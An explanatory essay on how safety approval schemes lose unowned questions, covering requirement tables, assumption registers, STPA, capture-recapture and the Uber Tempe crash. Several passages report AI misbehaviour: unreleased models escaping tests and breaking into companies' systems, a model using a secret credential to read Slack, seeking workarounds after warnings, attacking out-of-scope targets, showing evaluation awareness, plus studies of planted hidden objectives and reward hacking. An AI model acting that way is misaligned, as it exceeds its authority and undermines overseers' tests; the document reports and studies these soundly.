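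Google DeepMind's position is firmer, but by less than the two announcements in 2025 suggested. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, still has a section on harmful manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company, too, calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". Because there is a threshold and a test, an outsider can at least ask for the result, but the company wrote the framework and applies it to itself.

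### Incidents during testing

Most product laws apply once a company sells or releases something, on the assumption that a product still in testing can't do much harm to the public. Two AI companies gave regulators reason to doubt this in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which unreleased models had left a test environment. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Anthropic then reported that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

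The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a legal news service, explains that it is unclear what happens when a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

A company could argue that the exemption still applies because it had not released the model and never meant to test it on anyone else's systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing lends some support to this argument, since a temporary trial to gather data sounds more like something planned than an accident. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. His reading fits the purpose of the exemption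 better, because a contained experiment affects nobody outside it.

The European Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. An explanatory passage in the Act offers a basis for this. It exempts a company's own model from the usual duties if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that the company relies on to build its products might not qualify for this exemption, even if the model was never released.

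Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". A company planning a risky test needs to know beforehand whether it has to assess the risk and tell the regulator. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents.

There is also a case for keeping the exemption broad. Developers find many dangers by testing models, and a company that faced the full legal duties for every experiment might run fewer of them or move them outside Europe. The exemption works well as long as tests stay contained, but it leaves open who must show, before a test starts, that the containment is good enough.

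Regulators have also had trouble getting information. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that Europe had learned of one escape "from a corporate blog". The outlet reported that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models. The Commission has since sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

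Even if the Act applies, its penalties come late. The Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, but withdrawing a model from sale does little about one that the company has not yet released. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, somewhat understated these powers when he told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines.

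The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to consider what those models can do autonomously, although it describes its views on AI agents as preliminary. For now, much of the evidence about the testing stage comes from the companies' own rules. OpenAI's governance framework covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model evades oversight. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's review began. OpenAI responded that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

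## Finding unowned questions in the documents

A reader can look for unowned questions without access to a company's staff or systems, but an approval file can run to thousands of pages, and nobody reads all of them with one question in mind. Four methods make the search more systematic: a table of requirements against pillars, a register of each pillar's assumptions, a hazard analysis of the assessment process, and a search for phrases people use to leave something to others.

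### Requirements against pillars

Aircraft makers already draw up a table of this kind. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, part of the European aviation regulator's rules and guidance on certifying new designs, calls for the applicant to provide a checklist of each requirement, the proposed means of compliance and the documents that will contain the proof. The means of compliance have ten codes. For example, MC0 includes plain statements of compliance, MC2 is a calculation, MC6 is a flight test and MC8 is a simulation. Each type of evidence goes with certain documents, so an applicant who enters MC6 has to produce test programmes and reports.

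The applicant then groups the work into "compliance demonstration items", and EASA decides how closely to check each one. Every requirement must belong to at least one item. The applicant can show this with an extra column that lists the item for each requirement. If the data don't clearly show full coverage, EASA asks the applicant to state that every requirement is covered. This statement is much weaker evidence than the column, because an applicant can make it sincerely and still have overlooked a requirement.

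EASA also treats work that crosses specialisms as a reason for closer checking. It counts a demonstration of compliance as complex if several of its expert panels are involved and somebody has to manage the interfaces between them. Complexity raises the estimated chance that a failure to comply will go unnoticed, so EASA may check more of the work itself.

UN experts on automated driving have drafted similar tables with pillars instead of codes. UNECE's *AV safety elements and the Multi-Pillar Approach to certification*, a 2019 matrix, illustrated how simulation, track tests and road tests might apply to each element of an automated vehicle's safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group was developing a spreadsheet in June 2023 that matched safety requirements with assessment methods, and by October the experts had a draft annex that paired requirements with "applicable test pillars".

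A pillar can apply to a question without anyone in it being responsible for the answer. Some questions also need several pillars at once. *Testing and type approval*, from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development and testing, gives the example of exploring unknown hazards, which takes road tests, in-service monitoring and a catalogue of scenarios. In a table, that question would get three ticks, which could mean that three teams will each answer it, that each will supply part of the answer, or that each expects the others to answer it.

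To find out which, a reviewer can build a fuller table from the requirements, the test plans and the results:

1. Split each requirement into questions narrow enough for a test to answer.
2. Tick the pillars that could contribute.
3. Cite the result that answers each question, with the conditions of the test.
4. Name the owner, and confirm that the owner has accepted the question.
5. Write down what the owner can hold up if the evidence is missing.

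The output is a list of questions with blanks or weak entries in the last three columns. The invented file on police hand signals might produce these rows:

| Does the car stop for an officer... | Pillars ticked | Evidence | Owner | What the owner can hold up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at noon? | Simulation, track | 400 staged signals | Track team | Approval |
| at dusk? | Simulation, track, road | Simulated runs that assume the car sees the officer | Nobody | Nothing |
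| behind a passing van? | Track, monitoring | None yet | Monitoring team | The service, after approval |

Dusk has the most ticks, although nobody owns it and its only evidence assumes the answer.

Aviation has long used the coded version. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Appendix A to AMC 21.A.15(b) Means of compliance codes* lists the same ten codes, and the German armed forces' airworthiness guidance, *AMC und GM zur DEMAR 21*, has an appendix with the same title. Engineers evidently find it practical to keep a table with a row for every requirement, but that is little evidence of how many unowned questions the table reveals, particularly without the columns for owner and stopping power.

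The table's main weakness is that its rows come from the requirements. If no requirement mentions police officers, the table can be complete without a row for them. A row can also be filled in correctly and still depend on an assumption nobody has checked, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within seconds.

### Registers of assumptions

To build an assumption register, each team lists what it relies on but does not establish itself, and what it is prepared to guarantee to others. A reviewer then tries to match each item a team relies on with another team's guarantee. An item without a match is a question that one team has left to others and no other team has accepted.

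Safety engineers developed this idea for modular safety cases, in which separate teams write the arguments for separate parts of a system. Tim Kelly of the University of York set out the principles in the early 2000s, and a group of British avionics companies later developed them for military aircraft software. Suppose the software team's argument depends on the processor keeping one program from overwriting another's memory. That team can't prove this, so it records a dependency. A "safety case contract" then links the dependency to the part of the hardware team's argument that contains the proof. If the hardware team changes the processor, everyone can see which other arguments need rechecking.

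A match has to cover the conditions as well as the subject. Suppose the simulation team relies on the car recognising a police officer from at least 30 metres, at any time from dawn to dusk. The track team guarantees recognition from 35 metres, on wet and dry roads, in full daylight. The distance is more than enough, but the guarantee does not cover dusk, so that part of the item stays open. In general, a guarantee G is enough for an assumption A only if A is true whenever G is:

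G ⇒ A

A register can be fully matched and still be circular, like the simulator and the track tests that each depended on the other. Let S mean that the simulator correctly picks out the dangerous situations, and T that the track tests cover them. Each team guarantees its own claim as long as the other's is true:

S ⇒ T and T ⇒ S

Both guarantees hold whether S and T are both true or both false. The reviewer therefore has to trace each chain of assumptions back and check that it ends in evidence from outside the chain, such as the camera recordings from evening drives.

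The car industry uses two formal versions of this method. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, requires a carmaker and a supplier that share the development of a safety-related system to agree on who does which safety activity and what information they will exchange. The standard calls this a development interface agreement. It helps prevent hand-offs that the receiver never accepted, because the supplier sees its assigned activities before the work starts.

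A supplier may also develop a part before it knows which car the part will go into. ISO 26262 then requires the supplier to write down what it assumes about the car, for example that something will keep the camera's lens clean. A carmaker that buys the camera has to check that assumption. If the car has no lens washer, the carmaker or the supplier must change its design or show that the difference doesn't matter. The question of the dirty lens therefore gets an owner as soon as somebody can answer it.

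Applicants for aircraft certification produce about half of such a register. When they rely on analysis, EASA expects them to identify the software tools, assumptions and limitations, and to explain how they validated the tools. In its guidance on the certification programme, EASA does not ask them to match each assumption with somebody else's guarantee.

The method is harder to apply to automated driving. *Collection of research gaps*, notes by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren for their review of safety evidence, lists several problems with contract-based design, the engineering discipline that treats such assumptions and guarantees formally: engineers cannot formalise everything, the method may not scale to large systems, and contracts for AI components are still a subject for research. The last gap matters most for the officer at dusk, because a team that trains a neural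 network can usually offer only a success rate in the conditions it tested, while a hardware team can guarantee that a processor separates two programs' memory.

The register's main weakness is that people list only the assumptions they know they are making. Someone from another pillar can help by reading a result and asking what else would have to be true for it to hold. A track engineer who reads that the simulated car stopped 7 metres short of the officer is likely to ask when the car first detected the officer.

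### Hazard analysis of the assessment itself

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson based on her theory of accidents as failures of control. Engineers usually apply it to a product. They model a controller, such as a pilot or a computer, that gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it, and then ask which commands could be dangerous. It also works on an approval scheme if analysts treat the pillars and the authority as the controllers.

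The analysts need the scheme's rules and procedures, and people who know how the work is really done. They go through four steps:

1. State the loss to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it. Here, the loss is a death at a junction, and the hazard is that the authority approves a car without sound evidence that it obeys police signals.
2. Draw a diagram of who can instruct whom and what information comes back.
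3. Take each control action, meaning each instruction or decision, and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and write a rule to prevent it.

The third step uses a standard set of four ways a control action can be unsafe. Suppose the action is the authority's assessor ordering a track test of hand signals.

- **Not given when needed.** The assessor orders no test, although no evidence covers dusk.
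- **Given, but harmful.** The assessor orders a single run at noon. The file now contains a pass, and later readers take it as an answer about dusk.
- **Given too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The manufacturer runs the test and then changes the car's perception software, so the result describes an older version. If the order comes after approval, the public is already exposed.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long.** The engineers stop after ten successful runs, when the car could still fail about a quarter of such tests (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%, at 95% confidence). If they continue for thousands, they may use up track time that other questions needed.

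In the fourth step, the analysts ask why a competent assessor would fail to order the test at dusk. The assessor may believe that the simulation team has covered it, after reading "simulator validated" in a summary that left out the lighting conditions. To improve this feedback, the analysts could require the simulation team to give the assessor a list of conditions in which nobody has checked the simulator against physical measurements. The whole analysis produces a set of such rules, each with somebody who has to follow it.

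STPA can also find hand-offs that nobody wrote down, which is its advantage over a table or a register. In this example, the assessor never referred the question to anyone, so a search of the file would find no referral to follow.

Engineers have used STPA on many products, but less often on the bodies that oversee them. One early case is a 2005 analysis by Leveson and colleagues of NASA's plan for an Independent Technical Authority, set up after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The plan let senior engineers set technical requirements and rule on exceptions without answering to project managers. Leveson and colleagues used the theory behind STPA to compare each safety requirement with the responsibilities NASA had assigned. They found that engineers had no channel for raising concerns about the authority itself, because every channel for technical concerns went through the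 people who exercised it.

That was an unowned question in a safety scheme, and the analysts found it by comparing lists. But they also identified about 250 risks, far too many to treat as equally urgent. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five pillars with six control actions each give 120 cases (5 × 6 × 4) before anyone looks at a particular question such as hand signals. If the diagram shows only the official lines of authority, the analysts will miss the informal ones.

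### Following the phrases

The easiest method is a word search. The reader needs the current version of every document and a list of phrases such as "out of scope", "assumed", "to be confirmed" and "covered elsewhere". For each match, the reader writes out the full question behind the phrase and goes to the section or document that is supposed to answer it. The reader follows any further references until they lead to evidence on the question, evidence on an easier question, a place already checked, or nothing on the question at all. The result is a list of questions, each with the references followed and what the reader found at the end.

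In the 1990s, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center built a similar tool, which counted signs of unfinished or vague writing in requirements documents, including "TBD" (to be determined) and "as appropriate". A manager can use the count to estimate how much work remains. But a "TBD" that someone will fill in next week is counted the same way as one that three teams have each left to the others, so the reader still has to follow up on each phrase.

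The number of phrases a search finds is a poor measure of safety, because a search finds only questions that somebody mentioned. A candid company that explains the limits of every test will produce many matches, and can look worse than a secretive one that publishes only passing results and produces almost none.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, read alongside its Preparedness Framework, suits the table and the phrase search because the card is unusually open about what its tests leave out. However, the standard phrases work badly on it. In the alignment section, for example, "out of scope" refers to computer systems the model was not supposed to attack. Phrases like "does not establish" and "currently unclear" are more useful.

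The question of whether Astra would respect every limit in real settings leads through several sections. OpenAI cautions that the model's clean record on very hard hacking tasks "does not establish" that it would, and refers the reader to a simulation of coding work. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra write a new final turn for each. A monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for Sol.

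The simulation is much closer to ordinary work than a hacking contest is. An AI judge that compared simulated and original versions mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI describes the result as a signal about risk inside the company, because its customers use the model differently. The result is therefore evidence about how Astra behaves on OpenAI's own tasks, which is an easier question than how it behaves for customers.

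The card contains other evidence on customers. In tests set in realistic workplace applications, with the default confirmation rules for users, Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 3.0% of cases and Sol in 8.0%. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the results are better evidence that Astra is an improvement than they are of how often it misbehaves.

Another set of cross-references is nearly circular, although both sections involved contain real data. OpenAI asks readers to interpret the alignment results alongside the limitations of monitoring, and its monitoring section cites the alignment results as its reason for being confident about releasing a model that is harder to monitor than Sol. A reader who doubts the alignment tests therefore gets only limited reassurance from the monitoring, and there are grounds for doubt. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that the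 model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

The table combines both methods. Except in the first row, the last two columns describe what the alignment section states.

| Question about Astra | Phrase in the card | Where the path ends | Owner | What would hold up release |
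|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause severe harm through cyberattacks? | "meets our Critical threshold" | Expert tests and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Inadequate safeguards |
| Does it stay within its authority for customers? | "rather than as a direct measure" | Simulated tasks from OpenAI's staff | None named | No limit stated |
| Would other safeguards stop it from getting round warnings? | "would plausibly stop" | A judgement | None named | No limit stated |
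| Does it contact a user's other agents unprompted? | "none of the measurements below capture" | A promise of more evaluations | None named | No limit stated |
| Does it attack only targets it thinks are simulated? | "currently unclear" | Experiments still under way | UK AI Security Institute, for the research | Nothing, since the model is already out |

The first row has an owner because OpenAI's framework ties release to adequate safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections to OpenAI's leadership. The line of responsibility is clear, although everyone on it works for OpenAI.

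The framework also covers part of the question about authority, since a model could cause severe harm by exceeding its instructions during a cyberattack, but it doesn't suit smaller transgressions. In one flagged case from the simulation, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages. Many customers would object to that, even though few people would call it severe harm. OpenAI now has alignment tests that can block a model's use inside the company, but the alignment section gives no corresponding limit for release to customers.

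The question about getting round warnings concerns a test in which Astra, after being warned, looked for another way to finish its task in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol. OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards and believes they would have stopped many of the attempts. That is plausible, but rerunning the test with the safeguards on would show how many.

The strongest candidate for an unowned question is whether agents working for the same user contact each other without being asked. OpenAI noticed this in internal testing and states that none of its measurements in that section capture it. The company promises to keep developing its evaluations but sets no date. The behaviour may be harmless, and users would often want such agents to cooperate, but somebody still has to find out when they go beyond their tasks.

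The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took on the question about simulated targets after one of its tests. In simulated hacking challenges whose instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly banned internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute is studying whether this affected its behaviour. The institute has a method for answering the question, but it could not make OpenAI wait for the answer.

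A blank cell in such a table is a reason to ask OpenAI, which may have named an owner in an internal document. The entries can also go out of date quickly. The company was already rewriting the framework two weeks before it released Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Scoring the frameworks

Researchers can score many companies' documents against the same criteria instead of following one question through a single company's documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did this for 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%.

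Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying the others. Companies had the most to gain from copying in risk governance, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. In risk analysis, the combined best was only 39%, which suggests that no company has worked out how to do it well.

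Many frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or who has a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues also gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider", which is sensible because a company that says it "may consider" a test has not agreed to run it.

The scores still can't show who answers a particular question. The researchers looked at frameworks but not system cards, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means the scores can't be used to trace a question that passes from a framework to a system card. The choice of documents also affects the ranking. In this study, Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind got 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other kinds of evidence, gave Meta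 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Averaging hides gaps too. The study gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework with 75% in the first three and nothing in governance would get an overall score of 56%:

(75 + 75 + 75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 56

That is higher than the combined best of all 12 companies, yet a reader of the framework could not tell who could stop a release.

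A more basic problem is that the researchers score each criterion separately, while questions get lost between criteria. A company could describe a good test for manipulation and a powerful release committee, and earn full marks for both, even if the committee never had to see the test result. Companies also earn marks for having a process, whatever its quality. The researchers point out that a company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

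Written commitments have some force in California, where a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. Some have already broken promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it writes.

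## Estimating what all the pillars miss together

Documents can show which team is supposed to answer a safety question, but not whether that team would notice a real problem. An authority can learn more about this by planting known flaws and seeing who reports them, comparing the problems found under different pillars to estimate how many they all missed, or tracing a failure in use back to the people who could have prevented it.

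### Planting known flaws

Software testers have planted defects in programs for decades. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues recount in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001) that Mills proposed in 1972 adding invented defects to a program before testing it. If the testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and also 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones. The program would have had about 50 real defects, of which about 10 remain.

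This works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones, and critics argued in the 1980s that they are much easier. One remedy is to put back real defects that somebody found and removed earlier, as researchers did with requirements documents at a NASA centre in the 1990s. These defects are realistic, but they don't include any that nobody has found.

An AI developer can deliberately train a flaw into a model, as Marks and colleagues did in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. The flaw was a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking in which the model pursues high scores from the systems that grade it during training, even where that does not help the user. Three of four teams found the objective.

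A team can play this game only once per model, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later in 2025, some of the same researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models. They took 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into a model in four ways. An investigating agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

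With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. How the flaw was planted mattered just as much. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind is closest to a model whose flaw arose by accident, so a good score on planted flaws may not predict success on real ones.

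One of the tools gave the agent 50 summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program had already held with the model, much like giving one pillar another's report. The summaries slightly lowered the overall success rate, to 30.9%. Agents with the summaries were better at spotting a model that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, against 17 without them) but worse at spotting one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). They also questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up suspicions from the summaries. In another case, the summaries described the hidden behaviour directly, but the agents still misread it.

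These exercises measure how well one investigator finds a flaw. They don't test hand-offs, because each team or agent had to answer the whole question and could not leave any of it to someone else. A test of hand-offs needs at least two pillars and a flaw that raises a question one of them cannot answer alone.

Take the police officer at dusk. A small group from the authority and the manufacturer could prepare a copy of the car's software that recognises a raised hand at dusk only from 20 metres, and give it to the test teams without telling them. The simulation team assumes perfect perception, so it can't detect the flaw, but it should notice that it has no evidence about visibility and pass that question on. The group would then record one of four outcomes:

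- A team reports the flaw itself.
- A team passes the question on, and the receiver reports the flaw.
- A team passes the question on, and nobody answers it.
- Nobody mentions the question.

The third outcome shows that the question has no owner, provided that approval could have gone ahead without an answer. An easier version is to remove the dusk results from the file, without changing the software, and see whether anyone asks for them. In either version, the group must list every change it made and confirm that all of them have been reversed before the real approval.

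Such a test would show that a scheme can lose questions, but not precisely how often. If the teams lost 4 of 20 planted questions, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Teams may also be more careful than usual if they suspect a test, as AI models sometimes are.

### Estimating from the overlap

In 1973, Basin proposed a way to estimate the number of remaining defects without planting any. Two testers search the same program, and the defects the first one finds take the place of the planted ones. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

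Suppose pillar A finds 20 problems and pillar B finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 problems, or half. If B was just as likely to find the problems that A missed, it found about half of all the problems. B found 15, so the total is about 30. In general, if A finds n₁ problems, B finds n₂, they have m in common and the unknown total is N:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

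The two lists contain 25 different problems (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unfound. With small numbers, statisticians often prefer a version by Chapman, which gives an answer even if the lists have nothing in common:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5

The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Both pillars examine the same version of the system, and nobody fixes anything in between.
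2. They work separately.
3. Each pillar is equally likely to find any of the problems, although one pillar may be better than the other.
4. Somebody removes false alarms and correctly matches the entries that describe the same problem.

Matching problems is hard because teams can describe the same fault differently. The track team's "late braking for officer" and the road team's "poor detection in low sun" may be the same fault. If a reviewer fails to match two of the ten shared problems, the estimated total rises to 37.5 and the estimated number still unfound doubles from about 5 to 10. Ecologists face a similar problem when they misidentify an animal and count one that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which checks a capture-recapture estimate against a known total, compares false entries to these "ghost individuals".

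### Why the estimate is usually too low

The assumption that all problems are equally easy to find is the least realistic. Let p(q) be the chance that A finds problem q, and r(q) the chance that B does. On average, A finds N × E[p] problems, B finds N × E[r], and both find N × E[pr]. Putting these into the formula gives:

estimated total ≈ N × E[p]E[r] / (E[p]E[r] + Cov(p, r))

This is the same covariance that makes pillars miss the same questions. If it is positive, the estimate comes out below the true total.

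The shortfall can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, 900 easy and 100 hard, and each of two pillars misses 1% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Each then finds 941, with 907 in common, so the estimated total is 941² / 907 ≈ 976. Together they find 975 different problems, so the estimate implies that about one is left, when there are 25, nearly all of them hard.

If the pillars specialise, with the simulation team reporting mostly braking problems and the track team mostly perception problems, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate of missed problems will be far too high, even if each team is thorough. A reviewer should therefore compare only problems in areas that both pillars examined.

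The method also can't count unowned questions directly. If the simulation and track teams each leave hand signals to the other, neither list will include any hand-signal problems, and the estimate will omit them all. The method can show that the pillars' searches were incomplete, which is a reason to look harder, but it can't show where to look.

### How well it works in software inspection

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people read the same document or program and list its defects. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated this with 30 defects and ran each set of conditions 1,000 times. In one group of conditions, both inspectors were good, with a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. Chapman's formula gave these results:

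| Hard defects out of 30 | Average number found | Median estimate of the total | Actually left unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 30 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The estimate in every row is that about two defects are left. The median error is zero when all the defects are easy to detect, −27% when a third are hard and −53% when two-thirds are. When the hard defects are only somewhat harder, with a 32% chance of detection against 48% for the easy ones, the error is about −10%.

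El Emam and Laitenberger also checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. They assumed that a company wants its inspectors to find at least 57% of the defects. With 20 hard defects, a second inspection was almost always necessary, but decisions based on the estimate were right in only 19 of 1,000 runs. They still recommend Chapman's formula because, across the full range of conditions, it usually beat the common practice of never inspecting again.

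Briand and colleagues used records of real inspections. Professionals at the NASA centre had read requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects, and the researchers combined their results into many imaginary teams of different sizes. The formulas generally underestimated the total number of defects. The researchers considered a formula satisfactory if its typical error was within 20% and it produced no wild overestimates. No formula met that standard with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, the best formula was 27% too low. They recommend at least four inspectors and a formula that allows for differences in difficulty.

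*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by a separate group (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam), also found that the method's estimates are too low, and proposed a correction based on experience. A company would need past inspections with known results to set the correction, and few safety authorities have anything similar.

The true error may be larger than these studies suggest. Walia and Carver (2008) point out in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that earlier researchers had worked with a known number of defects. A list of known defects leaves out any that nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to detect.

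The estimate is most useful to a safety authority as a minimum. If two pillars covered the same safety questions and the formula gives an estimate of 40 remaining problems, the authority has good reason to delay approval, but it learns very little from an estimate of one. The UN scheme's five pillars are not equivalent to five inspectors, because an auditor reading documents and an engineer on a track rarely look for the same things.

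### Tracing a failure back

When something goes wrong in use, investigators can work backwards from the failure to the point where somebody left the question to someone else. They can use the same questions for a crash, a near miss or a complaint:

1. What question, if somebody had answered it beforehand, would have exposed the danger?
2. Which pillars could have answered it, and with what test?
3. Who had already seen a sign of the problem, and when?
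4. Did each of them answer the question, pass it on, answer an easier one or do nothing?
5. Did each receiver accept the question, and have a workable method, the necessary information and the power to stop?
6. Where did the trail end?
7. What other questions followed the same route?

Investigators can easily skip the last question once they have explained the accident, but answering it lets them use one failure to help prevent a different one.

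The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case to test them on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

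With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in such cases. After that, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert, begin to slow gradually and rely on the operator. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

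The question here is whether anything or anyone would stop the car for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had recognised this danger and trained its operators with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers.

| Who | Sign or knowledge of the problem | What happened to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Known limits of a system still in development | They left emergencies to the operator |
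| Operator | Training on jaywalkers | She accepted the task but was not watching the road |
| Supervisors | 18 operators caught breaking the phone rules in under a year | They rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars |
| Arizona | None recorded | It required only that someone could direct the car if necessary |
| NHTSA | None recorded | It invited voluntary safety reports, which it did not approve |

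The developers and the state both relied on the operator, who was in a poor position to respond. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as it fails less often. The car also didn't alert the operator when it began to hold off braking.

Uber had removed two other protections. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own self-driving system was in control, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In autumn 2017, it also went from two operators per car to one. Supervisors could have used the cameras to check whether the remaining operator was paying attention, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's video before the crash.

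Simulation or a track test could have answered the question earlier. When Uber simulated the crash afterward with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. A simulation before the crash might still have missed the fault, because it would also have had to reproduce the changing classifications. A staged crossing at night would have been a more direct test.

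The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The emphasis on the operator is defensible, because an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. But an investigation limited to her inattention would not have explained how the safety question ended up with her.

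The software would also have relied on the operator in other emergencies, such as a cyclist falling in front of the car, if it had detected the danger too late to avoid a crash. Teaching it about jaywalkers would not have changed that. Uber's later changes went further. The company stopped suppressing the brakes, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car and added a camera system that alerts supervisors when the driver looks away.

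Tracing suffers from hindsight bias, because warning signs look clearer to someone who knows the outcome. Investigators should therefore also ask how many similar signs led to nothing. They also need good records, as the inquiry into Boeing's missing door plug bolts showed.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Planted flaws | Capture-recapture | Incident tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because someone has to build realistic flaws and keep them secret | Low, because it uses results the pillars already have | High for a full inquiry, lower for a near miss |
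| Timing | Before approval | Before approval, once two pillars have results | After something has gone wrong |
| Unowned questions it can reveal | Those that a team passes on during the test | None directly, only signs of an incomplete search | Those behind a real failure, with the route they took |
| Main weakness | Nobody plants a flaw that nobody has imagined | Problems that are hard for every pillar | Questions that have not yet caused trouble |

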